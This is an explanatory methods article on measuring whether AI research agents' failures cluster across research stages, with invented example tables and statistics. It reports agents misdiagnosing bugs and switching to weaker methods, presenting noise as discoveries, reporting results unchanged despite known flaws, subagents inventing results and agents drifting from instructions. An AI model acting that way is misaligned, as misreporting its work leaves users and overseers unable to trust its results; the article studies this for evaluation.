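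Fei and colleagues describe an image-restoration task in which GLM-5.2 stopped several jobs in a way that clogged the graphics processor. A strong pretrained model then hung. The agent wrote down the true explanation at one point, but it still blamed a hardware incompatibility, dropped the strong model and submitted a weaker one it had trained itself. The misdiagnosis wasted about 100 tool calls and changed the method and the result. Misdiagnoses of this kind appeared in 6.4% of runs, and unhandled code errors or numerical faults in 25.8%.

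Engineering problems, one of the taxonomy's four root causes, account for only 7.9% of the 12,712 pattern matches. That share probably understates the harm from bugs, since a bug that the agent mistakes for a discovery is counted under a different root cause. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro built a classifier to tell the time of day from gene activity. The classifier gave the same answer for every sample and scored 16.7%, the same as guessing, but the agent reported this failure as evidence about biology. Fei and colleagues found artefacts or noise presented as insights in 52.4% of runs.

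A much smaller experiment provides the best evidence that debugging is no longer the main obstacle for frontier agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical barrier except one bug in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, largely for poor choices of data and experiments and for conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

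How much coding matters also depends on the task. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to rediscover known findings from machine-learning papers, given only the research question, the data and the evaluation criteria. On the 30 core tasks, which study the behaviour of language models, most errors arose in planning the research or forming the conclusion. On tasks that needed heavier computation, the main source of failure was implementation and execution. The agents ran 2025 models, so the balance may have changed since.

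### Losing track of information in a long context

A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. A long run produces more text than fits, so harnesses often summarize the earlier part, which can lose details. Even text that remains in the context may have little influence on what the model does next.

In the label-smoothing experiment, the agent might start with a sound design but drop a requirement when revising it, for example that both classifiers must train on the same faulty labels. A script then generates new faulty labels for the smoothed classifier, so the comparison mixes the effect of smoothing with the effect of different labels. During execution, the agent may overwrite finished results because it has forgotten which jobs are complete. In its conclusion, it may quote an accuracy from an abandoned early trial.

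If an agent forgot a requirement, its log would contain a correct statement of the requirement, followed later by actions that contradict it. This distinguishes forgetting from misunderstanding, where the early statement is already wrong. Work finished before the agent lost the information should be sound, so the errors should be in later stages and in anything the agent went back to change.

Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar, which they called instruction drift. Their two agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach, then ignored them. Both agents wrote papers that exceeded the page limit, and only one used its paid review credit as instructed. Kirgis and colleagues attributed this to detail being lost when the harness compacts the context.

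Two other findings make that explanation less certain, or at least narrower. The bug in the harness forced 14 resets in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost accumulated context each time. Yet the two runs showed the same kinds of failure and produced papers of similar quality. This is weak evidence that lost context did little harm, because there was only one run per question and the resets pointed the agent back to its project files. The researchers also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, where the agent read its instructions from a file on every turn. Most of the same failures returned, including experiments too small to support a conclusion, so an agent can do poor research even with its instructions in front of it.

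Some contradictions in a log are unrelated to memory. Fei and colleagues report that on one trade-economics task, Claude Sonnet 5 found the source paper, described its method as replicable and then used a different measure. It may have lost track of the method or decided that its own was easier. The run received a perfect score because its conclusion pointed in the right direction, so an outcome score would not have revealed the problem.

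### Failing to check results, or to act on the check

A missing check removes a chance to fix a mistake, whereas the other candidates cause the mistake itself. In the label-smoothing experiment, quickly comparing the two classifiers' settings would reveal the missing smoothing, and rereading the task before writing up would reveal the wrong measure. An agent that skips such checks lets mistakes of every kind survive at every stage.

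This can correlate failures even if the original mistakes are independent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each of four stages half the time. In half of its runs it checks carefully and repairs 80% of its mistakes, and in the other half it repairs none. It passes each stage with probability 0.90 in the careful runs and 0.50 in the careless ones, which gives an in-pipeline rate of 0.70. The end-to-end rate is

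$$\frac{0.90^4 + 0.50^4}{2} = 0.36$$

compared with a product of 0.24.

Another agent never checks its work. It passes each stage with probability 0.50 in every run, and its failures are independent, so the product rule predicts its results correctly even though it's a worse agent. A constant weakness can lower the pass rate at each stage, but a weakness correlates one agent's failures only if it does more damage in some runs than in others. The same is true of weaknesses in debugging and memory.

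The most common failure in the AutoResearch data is that the agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work and delivers the result unchanged, which happened in 82.5% of runs. One agent compared a simple method for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network that had barely learned anything. In its review, the agent called the headline result uninterpretable, but it still opened the abstract with the simple method's 22.4% advantage. Because most runs show this pattern, few are left to compare them with, although the pattern's severity could still vary.

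Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap between criticism and response. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They were better at checking particular facts. Subagents, helpers to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. One agent also found a statistical error behind a result that had briefly reversed its main finding. "Failure to check" may therefore cover two separate weaknesses, because these agents could verify a number but still fail to rethink an experiment.

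### Propagation and hard tasks

When errors propagate, a single mistake can cause failures at later stages even if the agent has no other weakness. Suppose the agent's design trains the ordinary classifier on correct labels and the smoothed one on faulty labels. Code that follows this design exactly will fail when a scorer compares it with a reference solution, and so will a conclusion that accurately reports the resulting numbers. The same agent would have written correct code if it had been given a correct design. If the failures had a shared cause, the agent would be likely to go wrong again even with a correct design, for example by rereading the question and misunderstanding it again.

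One FIRE-Bench task is a good example of propagation. In it, agents test whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The original researchers removed racial indicators from patients' notes, then added one race label at a time to otherwise identical text. All four agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained demographic clues. Even good code could not then have separated the effect of the label from the effect of those clues. Two of the agents scored zero in every run, and none averaged more than 34.2 out of 100.

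A mistake can also propagate to some results and spare others. In a weather-forecasting task described by Fei and colleagues, Qwen3.7 Max fixed half of a programming error and left a wrong divisor in the formula. This inflated every absolute forecast error by a factor of

$$\sqrt{240/121} \approx 1.41$$

so the agent reported 37.9 metres when the correct figure was about 26.9. The ratios between forecasting systems were unaffected because the factor cancelled. Whether the conclusion stage failed depends on whether the scorer asks for the absolute error or for the better system. The judge found errors that spread and compounded across stages in 23.8% of all runs.

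The simplest way for one weakness to cause failures at several stages is to end the run early. On another task, Qwen3.7 Max wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction and stopped after about 65 seconds, although nobody was there to reply. A scorer who marks the missing stages as failures will record several, all caused by one misjudgement about how the agent was supposed to work.

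Hard tasks can produce clusters of failures without any link between the stages. A task might combine a vague question with badly documented code and noisy measurements. If a test set mixes such tasks with easy ones, failures at different stages will be correlated across the set, even if they are independent within each task. All four agents did badly on the racial-bias task, which could partly reflect its difficulty.

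Repeated runs help guard against the confusion to some extent. On a FIRE-Bench task about whether language models can tell that they are being evaluated, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.1. Those figures are consistent with two perfect scores and a zero. The agent and the task were the same each time, so the difference arose within the runs. But a final score can't show whether the bad run contained one fatal mistake or several.

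### When success at one stage makes another fail

Stages also share a limited budget of time and money. In one label-smoothing run, the agent may spend most of its budget debugging the code, then write a hurried conclusion without checking the variation between repeats. In another, it may accept its first version of the code and have plenty of time left for analysis. Suppose half of an agent's runs are of each kind. When it debugs at length, it passes implementation 90% of the time and conclusion 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the rates are 50% and 90%. Each stage then has an in-pipeline pass rate of 0.70, so independence would give a 0.49 chance of passing both. The actual rate is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 in either kind of run. The dependence is negative, so multiplying the two stages' pass rates overestimates the chance of passing both.

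An ambitious design could have the same effect. More datasets, more repeats and better controls raise the design score, but they also make the experiment harder to code and slower to run.

Research stages compete for resources only when resources run short. Both Opus 4.8 agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so the money spent on debugging is unlikely to explain their weak conclusions. A shortage is a more likely explanation for the flaws in the GPT-5.6 Sol paper, which had badly formatted figures and no appendices. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the time trying out hypotheses and began to scale up its chosen solution only after spending most of the money, which left a few hundred dollars for writing.

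Even there, the sign of the dependence isn't obvious. Long exploration may have harmed the later stages, which would be negative dependence. But the shortage affected both the large experiments and the writing, which would make those two fail in the same run. A plan that underestimates the resources the work needs can also harm every later stage. In the AutoResearch data, MiniMax M3 tried to reproduce a robotic grasping method with images of 64 × 64 pixels instead of 4056 × 3040, and 12 passes through the training data instead of 139. It succeeded on none of its test cases and declared the hypothesis false. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that limited budgets may have caused some of the premature stopping and shallow searching, but they do not report how failures varied with the budget remaining.

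### From failure labels to causes

It's tempting to read the AutoResearch taxonomy as direct evidence of shared causes, because it sorts failures both by stage and by root cause. One of its four root causes is "grounding", a disconnect between what the agent claims and what its code, data or sources support. It turns up at every stage:

| Stage | Grounding failure | Share of 800 runs |
|---|---|---|
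| Ideation | The experiment doesn't test the stated hypothesis | 52.5% |
| Retrieval | The agent finds relevant knowledge and doesn't use it | 33.9% |
| Execution | The code differs from the method the agent claims | 72.1% |
| Analysis | The conclusion doesn't follow from the results | 77.5% |
| Writing | No code or log supports a claim in the report | 60.5% |
| Review | The agent finds a flaw that isn't there | 0.4% |

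These rows share a root cause because the taxonomy assigns every pattern to exactly one of four root causes. The assignment is a reasonable hypothesis about why such failures happen, but it can't show that the same thing went wrong at each stage of a particular run.

High rates at several stages also do not show that the failures coincide more often than chance would predict. If the ideation, execution and analysis failures in the table were independent, 0.525 × 0.721 × 0.775, or 29%, of runs would contain all three. The limits from the previous section allow anything from 2% to 52.5%. Even if the three failures were unrelated, a reader could therefore find dozens of runs with a bad design, unfaithful code and an unsupported conclusion, each of which would seem to result from a single weakness.

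The judge's instructions also partly explain why runs have failures recorded at several stages. An automatic checker normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than 28 issues, though the minimum was lower for runs that left little to examine. It also required at least three issues for ideation, four for retrieval, ten for execution, and three each for analysis, writing and review. After a rejection, the judge had to find at least five more. These quotas made the judge look closely at every stage, which is useful for building a catalogue of failures, but they also mean that the judge lists faults at every stage even for a good run.

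Several patterns also overlap. An agent that notices a broken comparison but reports the result anyway could receive three labels: ignoring counterevidence in its analysis, overclaiming in its report and leaving a known flaw uncorrected in its review. FIRE-Bench has the opposite limitation. A language model traced each wrong or missing claim to the stage where the error first arose, and the researchers checked its work. A bad design that also spoiled the code and the conclusion therefore counts only as a planning error. This is a sensible way to find where errors start, but it discards the information needed to see which stages fail together.

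The labels are fairly reliable. On 50 runs that human experts also annotated, the judge's agreement with them on individual patterns had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Fei and colleagues are less confident in labels that require judging the agent's reasoning, which are also the labels most relevant to misunderstanding and failure to check. Even agreement on a label would not establish the cause. Kirgis and his coauthors discussed the same runs and disagreed about whether the agents responded poorly to setbacks because they lacked creativity, locked in to early beliefs or were short-sighted.

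Fei and colleagues trace the three largest root causes to one deficit, the lack of a "metacognitive loop" in which the agent checks its work, revises it and questions its approach. They attribute this deficit to the models because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations of model and harness. But six of the eight used the same harness, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of the model from those of the harness. The combinations also shared their tasks, their judge and the judge's quotas. If the deficit is as universal as they suggest, it would lower the success rate at every stage but might add little correlation between the stages of any one agent's runs.

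Their annotations are public, so anyone can test independence more directly by counting how many runs contain two given failures and comparing that count with the number expected if the failures were independent. Preferably, the two failure patterns would have definitions that don't overlap. A higher count than expected would show that the failures cluster. Learning whether a misunderstanding was responsible would still require correcting it and seeing whether the later stages improve.

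## Collecting stage results that can reveal correlation

To find out whether failures cluster, a tester has to know which stages each run passed, not just the stage averages. Shuffling the conclusion column in the ten invented label-smoothing runs would pair most conclusion verdicts with another run's design and code. The agent would still pass the conclusion stage in five runs out of ten, but the number of runs that pass every stage might change. Rearranging the columns could produce any end-to-end rate from 0 to 0.50 without changing a single stage average.

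### One row per run

The dataset needs one row for each run, including the runs that went badly, with these columns:

- the model and harness, with their versions
- the task and its version
- the repeat number, which separates several runs at the same task by the same agent
- a verdict for each stage
- the end-to-end verdict, which is a pass only if every stage passed

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results, keeps similar records. It links each trial to a task version, an agent configuration, the files the agent submitted and a judgment on every item of the grading rubric. Nobody can regrade a run without the submitted files.

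Start times are also worth recording, because a server that slows down for an hour can cause failures at several stages of every run in progress. A tester who ran one model during that hour and another model later would blame the first model. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the conditions of their two-agent experiment one after another within about four hours, and say they would interleave them in a replication.

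### What each stage is scored against

When an agent writes code for its own bad design, the tester can compare the code with that design or with a reference solution. Suppose 80% of an agent's designs are sound, and its code follows the design 80% of the time, whether or not the design is sound. Code that follows a bad design never matches the reference.

| Code scored against | Design rate | Implementation rate | Product | Both pass | Phi |
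|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own design | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| A reference design | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The agent's work is the same under both scoring methods, but the correlation between stages is zero when the code is scored against the agent's own design and strong when it is scored against a reference. Scoring against a reference includes propagation, where a flawed design leads to flawed code. Scoring against the agent's own design leaves propagation out, so any correlation that remains must come from something else, such as a misunderstanding or a hard task. The share of runs that pass both stages is the same under either method, because code that follows a sound design is sound.

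Recording both verdicts takes one more grading step and lets the tester see how much of the correlation is due to propagation. Some stages can be graded by only one method. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) could score some stages on separate test data but others only when an earlier stage was correct.

### Partial credit is not a pass rate

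An average partial score of 50% can mean a pass rate of 50%, if half the designs are perfect and the rest score zero, or a pass rate of 0%, if every design is half right.

*RSIAgent* (2026) defines the two measures for N tasks, where the agent's score on task i is a number sᵢ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

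The second sum counts only the tasks with full marks. If each task has k equally weighted criteria and the average partial score is s̄, written as a fraction, the pass rate can lie anywhere in this range:

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-k(1-\bar{s})\right) \le \text{pass rate} \le \bar{s}$$

With 27 criteria, an average of 98% is compatible with any pass rate from 46% to 98%. If the average is below about 96%, the pass rate could be zero.

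The figure of 27 is realistic, since *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long tasks on a desktop computer, has about 27 checkpoints per task. It introduced partial credit because pass/fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and one that missed only a final check. On this test, the model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) earned 48.4% of the partial credit and fully completed 18.5% of the tasks. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes three models that, at an intermediate point in training, had partial scores between 24.2% and 30.6% and completion rates between 0.9% and 9.3%.

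A correlation between two stages' partial scores doesn't show that runs passing one stage tend to pass the other, because most of the variation may be among runs that fail both. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded a graded score and a pass/fail verdict for each agent, but calculated dependence only from the verdicts.

A tester who converts scores to verdicts has to choose a pass mark, preferably before seeing the results. *PAPERBENCHX* counts a task as fully reproduced if its score is above 0.9. Its tasks have about 34 rubric items on average, so with equal weights an agent could miss three and still pass. That may be reasonable for a whole reproduction, but it's risky for a single stage. In the label-smoothing experiment, one missed item could be the requirement that both classifiers train on the same faulty labels, and missing it ruins the comparison. Requiring a run to meet every item on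 a list of essential criteria avoids this better than a percentage does.

### Repeats and isolated stages

Researchers need at least two runs per task, and preferably more, to tell a hard task from a run that went wrong, although running each task once covers the most tasks for a given budget. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that involve calling web services. Every model passed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share a model passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. A single attempt per task would have hidden most of that difference in reliability.

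If the budget allows, the tester can also measure the isolated rates and calculate the setting factor from them. These results belong in a separate table because an isolated design test and an isolated coding test share no run, so pairing their results would produce a meaningless correlation.

### Stages never reached

Many runs end early, so their later stages have no verdict. Suppose an agent passes each stage it attempts with probability 0.70, regardless of earlier results, and stops at its first failure.

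| Unreached stages | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Product | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Left out | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Counting unreached stages as failures makes the end-to-end rate look more than eight times the product prediction and gives a phi coefficient of 0.64 between design and implementation. All of this dependence comes from the stopping rule, since the agent never tries to write code after a bad design. Counting this way is still correct for some purposes, such as measuring how often a run produces working code (0.49).

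Leaving out the unreached stages gives a product of exactly 0.24 because the remaining rates are conditional, and by the chain rule their product always equals the end-to-end rate. The match is therefore not evidence of independence. No run with a bad design has an implementation verdict, so the data can't be used to detect any correlation between the two stages.

The missing verdicts could even change the sign of the covariance between design and implementation. If the agent had continued after every bad design, its implementation pass rate would have been between 0.49, if all the extra attempts had failed, and 0.79, if all had passed. The covariance would have been +0.147 in the first case and −0.063 in the second.

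The safest approach is to give unreached stages their own code and record why the run stopped. The tester can then calculate the rates with those stages counted as failures and with them excluded. Better still, the instructions can require the agent to submit something for every stage, even after a failure. A tester who restarts a stalled run with a correct input should mark the later verdicts as assisted, because the agent did not reach those stages on its own.

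If a machine crashes before the agent has done anything, the run provides no evidence about the agent. *RSIAgent* counts one of its 82 desktop tasks as zero after a setup failure, which makes little difference to an average. In a table of stage results, the same convention would add a run that failed every stage. *PAPERBENCHX* separates infrastructure failures from an agent's failure to submit working code.

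Dropping runs with missing results is safe only if the results are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the agent was doing. In a supplementary test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a model from Meta returned no text on 1,352 of 2,000 tasks. They suspect it would have failed many of these tasks anyway, so the remaining results may overstate its performance.

Sometimes different stages are missing results for different runs. Kon and colleagues checked execution on 56 to 420 of EXP-Bench's 461 tasks, depending on the agent, after discarding runs that broke the rules. Correlating execution with design requires calculating both rates on the runs that have both verdicts.

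### One judge for every stage

Scoring can also create correlation. A judge model that reads a whole run may overlook a bad design because the final report is polished, or mark down a sound conclusion after finding a bug. In human raters, this is called the halo effect. The resulting error matters most when success is rare. If four independent stages each succeed about 32% of the time, the true end-to-end success rate is about 1%. A judge that wrongly passes every stage in 2% of runs would triple the measured end-to-end rate to about 3%, while raising each stage's measured rate by little more than one percentage point.

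There is good evidence that a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on what else it is grading. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the verdicts judges gave when grading criteria one at a time with those they gave when grading them all at once. On a set of medical conversations, the language model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria, but its verdicts matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Repeating the same grading almost always gave the same verdicts, so chance does not explain the differences. The comparison does not establish that grading all the criteria at once made the verdicts more alike, which would inflate a correlation.

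*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in essay scoring. After a statistical adjustment, scores for different qualities of an essay still had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across individual judges. The paper also notes that unadjusted correlations mostly reflect real differences between writers, since good writers tend to be good at several things. Correlated verdicts across research stages therefore don't prove that the judge is biased.

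One precaution is to grade each stage in a separate request that includes only that stage's files and the inputs needed to understand them. The tester can then check the result by splitting a sample of perhaps 100 runs into stages, shuffling them, and having them regraded blind, with no grader seeing two stages of the same run. If the correlation is weaker in the regraded sample, the original judge probably created part of it. When successes are rare, the sample should include every run that passed all its stages, with weights to correct for the oversampling.

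Using several judge models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared a specialized grading model with language models from three other companies. On the grading model's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have given about 50%. People should therefore do at least some of the regrading.

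Spot checks of accuracy can't show whether scoring errors hide or create correlation, because they ignore which run each error belongs to. Bragg and colleagues report that a human reviewer of AstaBench judged 92% of 50 rubric scores correct. If a judge wrongly failed 8% of passing stages, independently of one another, it would fail at least one stage in 28% of the runs that truly passed all four. Scattered errors like these lower the measured end-to-end rate and hide correlation, while errors concentrated in the same runs create correlation in the results.

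### Final grades and broken tasks

Some benchmarks grade the end-to-end result separately, and that grade may not check every stage. In APIFlow-Bench, for example, the grades for long tasks skip some intermediate steps. A run can then count as a success even though a stage failed. The end-to-end rate can exceed the product of the stage rates partly because the final test is easier, and that excess looks the same as positive dependence between stages.

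Evaluators can check the end-to-end verdict by deriving a second one from the stage verdicts and listing the runs where the two disagree. A final grade based only on the agent's report is especially suspect. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, in 16% of AstaBench's rubric assessments, the report appeared to satisfy the criterion but conflicted with the agent's code or output files.

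A broken task that nobody can pass has the opposite effect on the end-to-end rate but also creates correlation. If no agent can pass any stage of a tenth of the tasks, the data match the shared-cause model with c = 0.1. That value produced a phi of 0.26 in the earlier example with stage rates of 0.70, but here the correlation would not reflect a weakness in the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes 4.7% of the failures it recorded to broken tasks, including websites that blocked automated visitors. It recommends replaying a sample of tasks before release to confirm that someone can solve them.

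Wan and colleagues tested whether each grader would pass the reference solution and fail both an empty submission and one with deliberately corrupted evidence. The same tests would work for the grader at each research stage. But they are not sufficient, since a reviewer who tried to fool the finished graders found six ways to do it.

After the runs, Wan and colleagues also listed the 18 of 226 long tasks that no model had passed, each with 95 failed attempts. A reference solution passed the grader every time, but the graders checked steps that the instructions didn't mention. They leave open whether these unmentioned steps or the models' limits caused the failures, and they report their results with and without these tasks. For research tasks with a very low end-to-end pass rate, this screen would flag nearly all of them. It makes more sense to look for tasks on which no model passed one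 particular stage, and then read those tasks by hand.

### A filled-in table

The table below shows invented data for two models, two tasks and three repeats. The second task is to find out whether pruning a neural network (removing its small weights) lowers its accuracy. A 1 is a pass, a 0 is a failure, N is a stage the agent never reached, and X is a run lost to a machine failure.

| Model | Task | Repeat | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | End-to-end | Note |
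|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smoothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A | Smoothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Took random scatter for an effect |
| A | Smoothing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Right answer from a wrong experiment |
| A | Pruning | 1 | 1 | 0 | N | N | 0 | Gave up on the code |
| A | Pruning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A | Pruning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Misread the question |
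| B | Smoothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | N | 0 | Ran out of time |
| B | Smoothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| B | Smoothing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| B | Pruning | 1 | X | X | X | X | X | Machine failed at the start |
| B | Pruning | 2 | 0 | N | N | N | 0 | Asked for help and stopped |
| B | Pruning | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drew a conclusion from a crashed job |

Without the lost run, three of 11 runs passed every stage, an end-to-end rate of 0.27. If the six empty cells for unreached stages count as failures, the stage rates are 7/11, 6/11, 6/11 and 4/11, and their product is 0.07. If those cells are left out, the rates are 7/11, 6/10, 6/9 and 4/8, and the product almost doubles to 0.13. This second set of rates is neither in-pipeline nor conditional, because some runs continued after a failure and others stopped.

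### How many runs are enough

Eleven runs are far too few to support any conclusion about correlation. Correlation is hardest to detect when success is rare, as it often is for complete research tasks. This table assumes a true end-to-end success rate of 1% and independent runs.

| Runs | Expected all-pass runs | Chance of none | 95% interval for the rate if the expected number occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
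| 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 5% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically zero | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Suppose the stage rates predict an end-to-end success rate of 0.3%, but the true rate is 1%. In 300 runs, the tester would expect three successes instead of about one. But even if the prediction were right, three or more successes would occur about 6% of the time. In 1,000 runs, the tester would expect ten successes instead of three, and a correct prediction would produce ten or more only about 0.1% of the time.

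Repeated runs at one task count for less than the same number of runs at different tasks, because their results tend to agree. If every task has m repeats and the correlation between repeats is ρ, statisticians divide the number of runs by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

On the longest tasks in APIFlow-Bench, each model made 55 runs, five in each of 11 simulated environments. Wan and colleagues estimate that treating these runs as independent would make the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. Because an interval narrows with the square root of the number of runs, the 55 runs contain about as much information as 14 independent ones. The design effect is therefore about 4, and ρ is about 0.75. With the same ρ, 1,000 runs made up of 200 tasks and five repeats would contain about as much information as 250 independent runs, and the ten expected successes might all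 come from two tasks that the agent passed every time.

Measuring correlation between two stages takes fewer runs than measuring it across all four. If four independent stages each have a pass rate of 0.32, about three of 300 runs would pass every stage, but about 30 would pass both stages in any given pair. The useful number is the count of runs in the rarest of a pair's four possible outcomes: both stages pass, both fail, only the first passes, or only the second passes.

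Double failures, in which both agents fail, are usually rare when the agent is very capable. In the supplementary test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the Meta model had 635 usable runs. At least one agent failed in only ten of them, and both failed in one. Both agents therefore failed in an estimated 10% of failing runs, with a 95% interval from 0 to 33%. A tester who expects failures to be this rare should choose the number of runs based on how many double failures those runs are likely to produce.

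## Measuring whether stages fail together

With one row per run, a tester can count how often two stages failed in the same run and compare the count with what independence predicts. Suppose one agent attempts 40 research tasks five times each, and a grader compares its designs and its code with reference solutions. The 200 invented runs divide like this:

| | Implementation passes | Implementation fails | Total |
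|---|---|---|---|
| Design passes | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Design fails | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If the stages were independent, we would expect the agent to pass both in 84 of the 200 runs (0.70 × 0.60 = 42%) and fail both in 24 (0.30 × 0.40 = 12%). It passed both in 100 and failed both in 40.

### Four statistics for one table

| Statistic | Calculation | Value | Value if independent | Question it answers |
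|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi coefficient | (100×40 − 40×20) / √(140×60×120×80) | 0.36 | 0 | How strong is the correlation between the two verdicts? |
| Odds ratio | (100×40) / (40×20) | 5 | 1 | How many times higher are the odds of bad code after a bad design? |
| Overlap (Jaccard) | 40 / (40+20+40) | 0.40 | 0.21 | When at least one stage fails, how often do both fail? |
| Observed over predicted joint passes | 100 / 84 | 1.19 | 1 | How far off is the product of the two pass rates? |

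Multiplying phi by the standard deviations of the two verdicts gives their covariance, which is the error of the product rule, here 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08. The last row is the dependence factor from earlier, for two stages instead of four.

The odds ratio compares the odds of code failure after a bad design with the odds after a good one. After a bad design, the code failed in 40 runs and passed in 20, so the odds of failure were 2. After a good design, it failed in 40 runs and passed in 100, so the odds were 0.4. The odds ratio is therefore 2 / 0.4, or 5.

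Overlap leaves out the runs that passed both stages. Brusco, Cradit and Steinley (2021), in *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, trace this choice to ecology and biology, where finding two species at the same site is more informative than finding neither. It suits an engineer who wants to know how often a backup fails along with the main system. It's an odd choice for a research agent, because joint passes are what a forecaster is trying to predict. The overlap expected from independent stages also varies with their failure rates. It is 0.18 if each of two stages fails 30% of the time and 0.43 if each fails 60% of the time, so an overlap of 0.40 means little without this baseline.

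The ratio in the last row becomes unstable when the predicted count is tiny. If independence predicts 0.2 joint passes and one occurs by luck, the ratio is 5. Medical researchers have the same problem with pairs of rare diseases. *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* screens pairs using a threshold of one joint case predicted under independence.

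A low correlation needs checking as much as a high one. *CREBench* (2026) tests language models on reverse-engineering cryptographic programs and reports phi for pairs of sub-tasks. Phi was surprisingly low between recovering the encryption key and recovering the plaintext, although the second normally requires the first. Manual analysis revealed several causes, including that some models confused the key with another cipher input and submitted the wrong value. A research agent that writes a sound design but submits the wrong file would weaken a correlation in the same way.

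### Why the failure rate matters

Suppose a second agent is better at design and fails at it in only 18 of 200 runs. As with the first agent, a bad design raises the code's failure rate from two sevenths to two thirds.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 100 | 130 |
| Only implementation fails | 40 | 52 |
| Only design fails | 20 | 6 |
| Both fail | 40 | 12 |
| Phi | 0.36 | 0.23 |
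| Odds ratio | 5 | 5 |
| Overlap | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Observed over predicted joint passes | 1.19 | 1.05 |

Making bad designs rarer multiplies both counts in the "design fails" row by the same number. This doesn't change the odds ratio, because one count is in its numerator and the other is in its denominator, so the number cancels. The same holds for the other row and for either column. Phi depends on the row and column totals, which are in its denominator and don't cancel. For the second agent, phi couldn't exceed 0.46 even if every bad design led to bad code, because the code fails in many runs where the design was fine. For the first agent, the maximum is 0.80. Luck (2019), in *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table*, notes that this dependence on the totals led statisticians to divide phi by its maximum, which here gives 0.44 and 0.51.

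Luck also argues that the odds ratio alone is unsuitable as a measure of effect size, since very different proportions can produce the same value. The odds ratio is 5 for these two agents, whose rate of bad code rises from 29% to 67% after a bad design, but it is also 5 for an agent whose rate rises from 1% to just under 5%.

A stable odds ratio does not mean a stable shared cause either, because the ratio also depends on how often stages fail for unrelated reasons. In the earlier shared-cause model, with one run in ten ruined, the odds ratio is 3.3 when each stage passes 78% of the other runs and 45 when each stage passes 95% of them. The ratio is higher in the second case because unrelated failures are rarer and obscure the shared cause less.

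In the two-agent experiment described earlier, the ranking of the conditions depended on the choice of statistic. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted beforehand that the agents' failures would be most dependent when both agents used the same model, less dependent when they used two models from one company, and least dependent when the models came from different companies.

| Model behind the second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Tasks where only the second fails | Overlap | Phi | Odds ratio |
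|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 39% | 37% | 52 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 784 |
| Smaller, from the same company | 39% | 51% | 757 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 131 |
| From another company | 38% | 37% | 225 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 107 |

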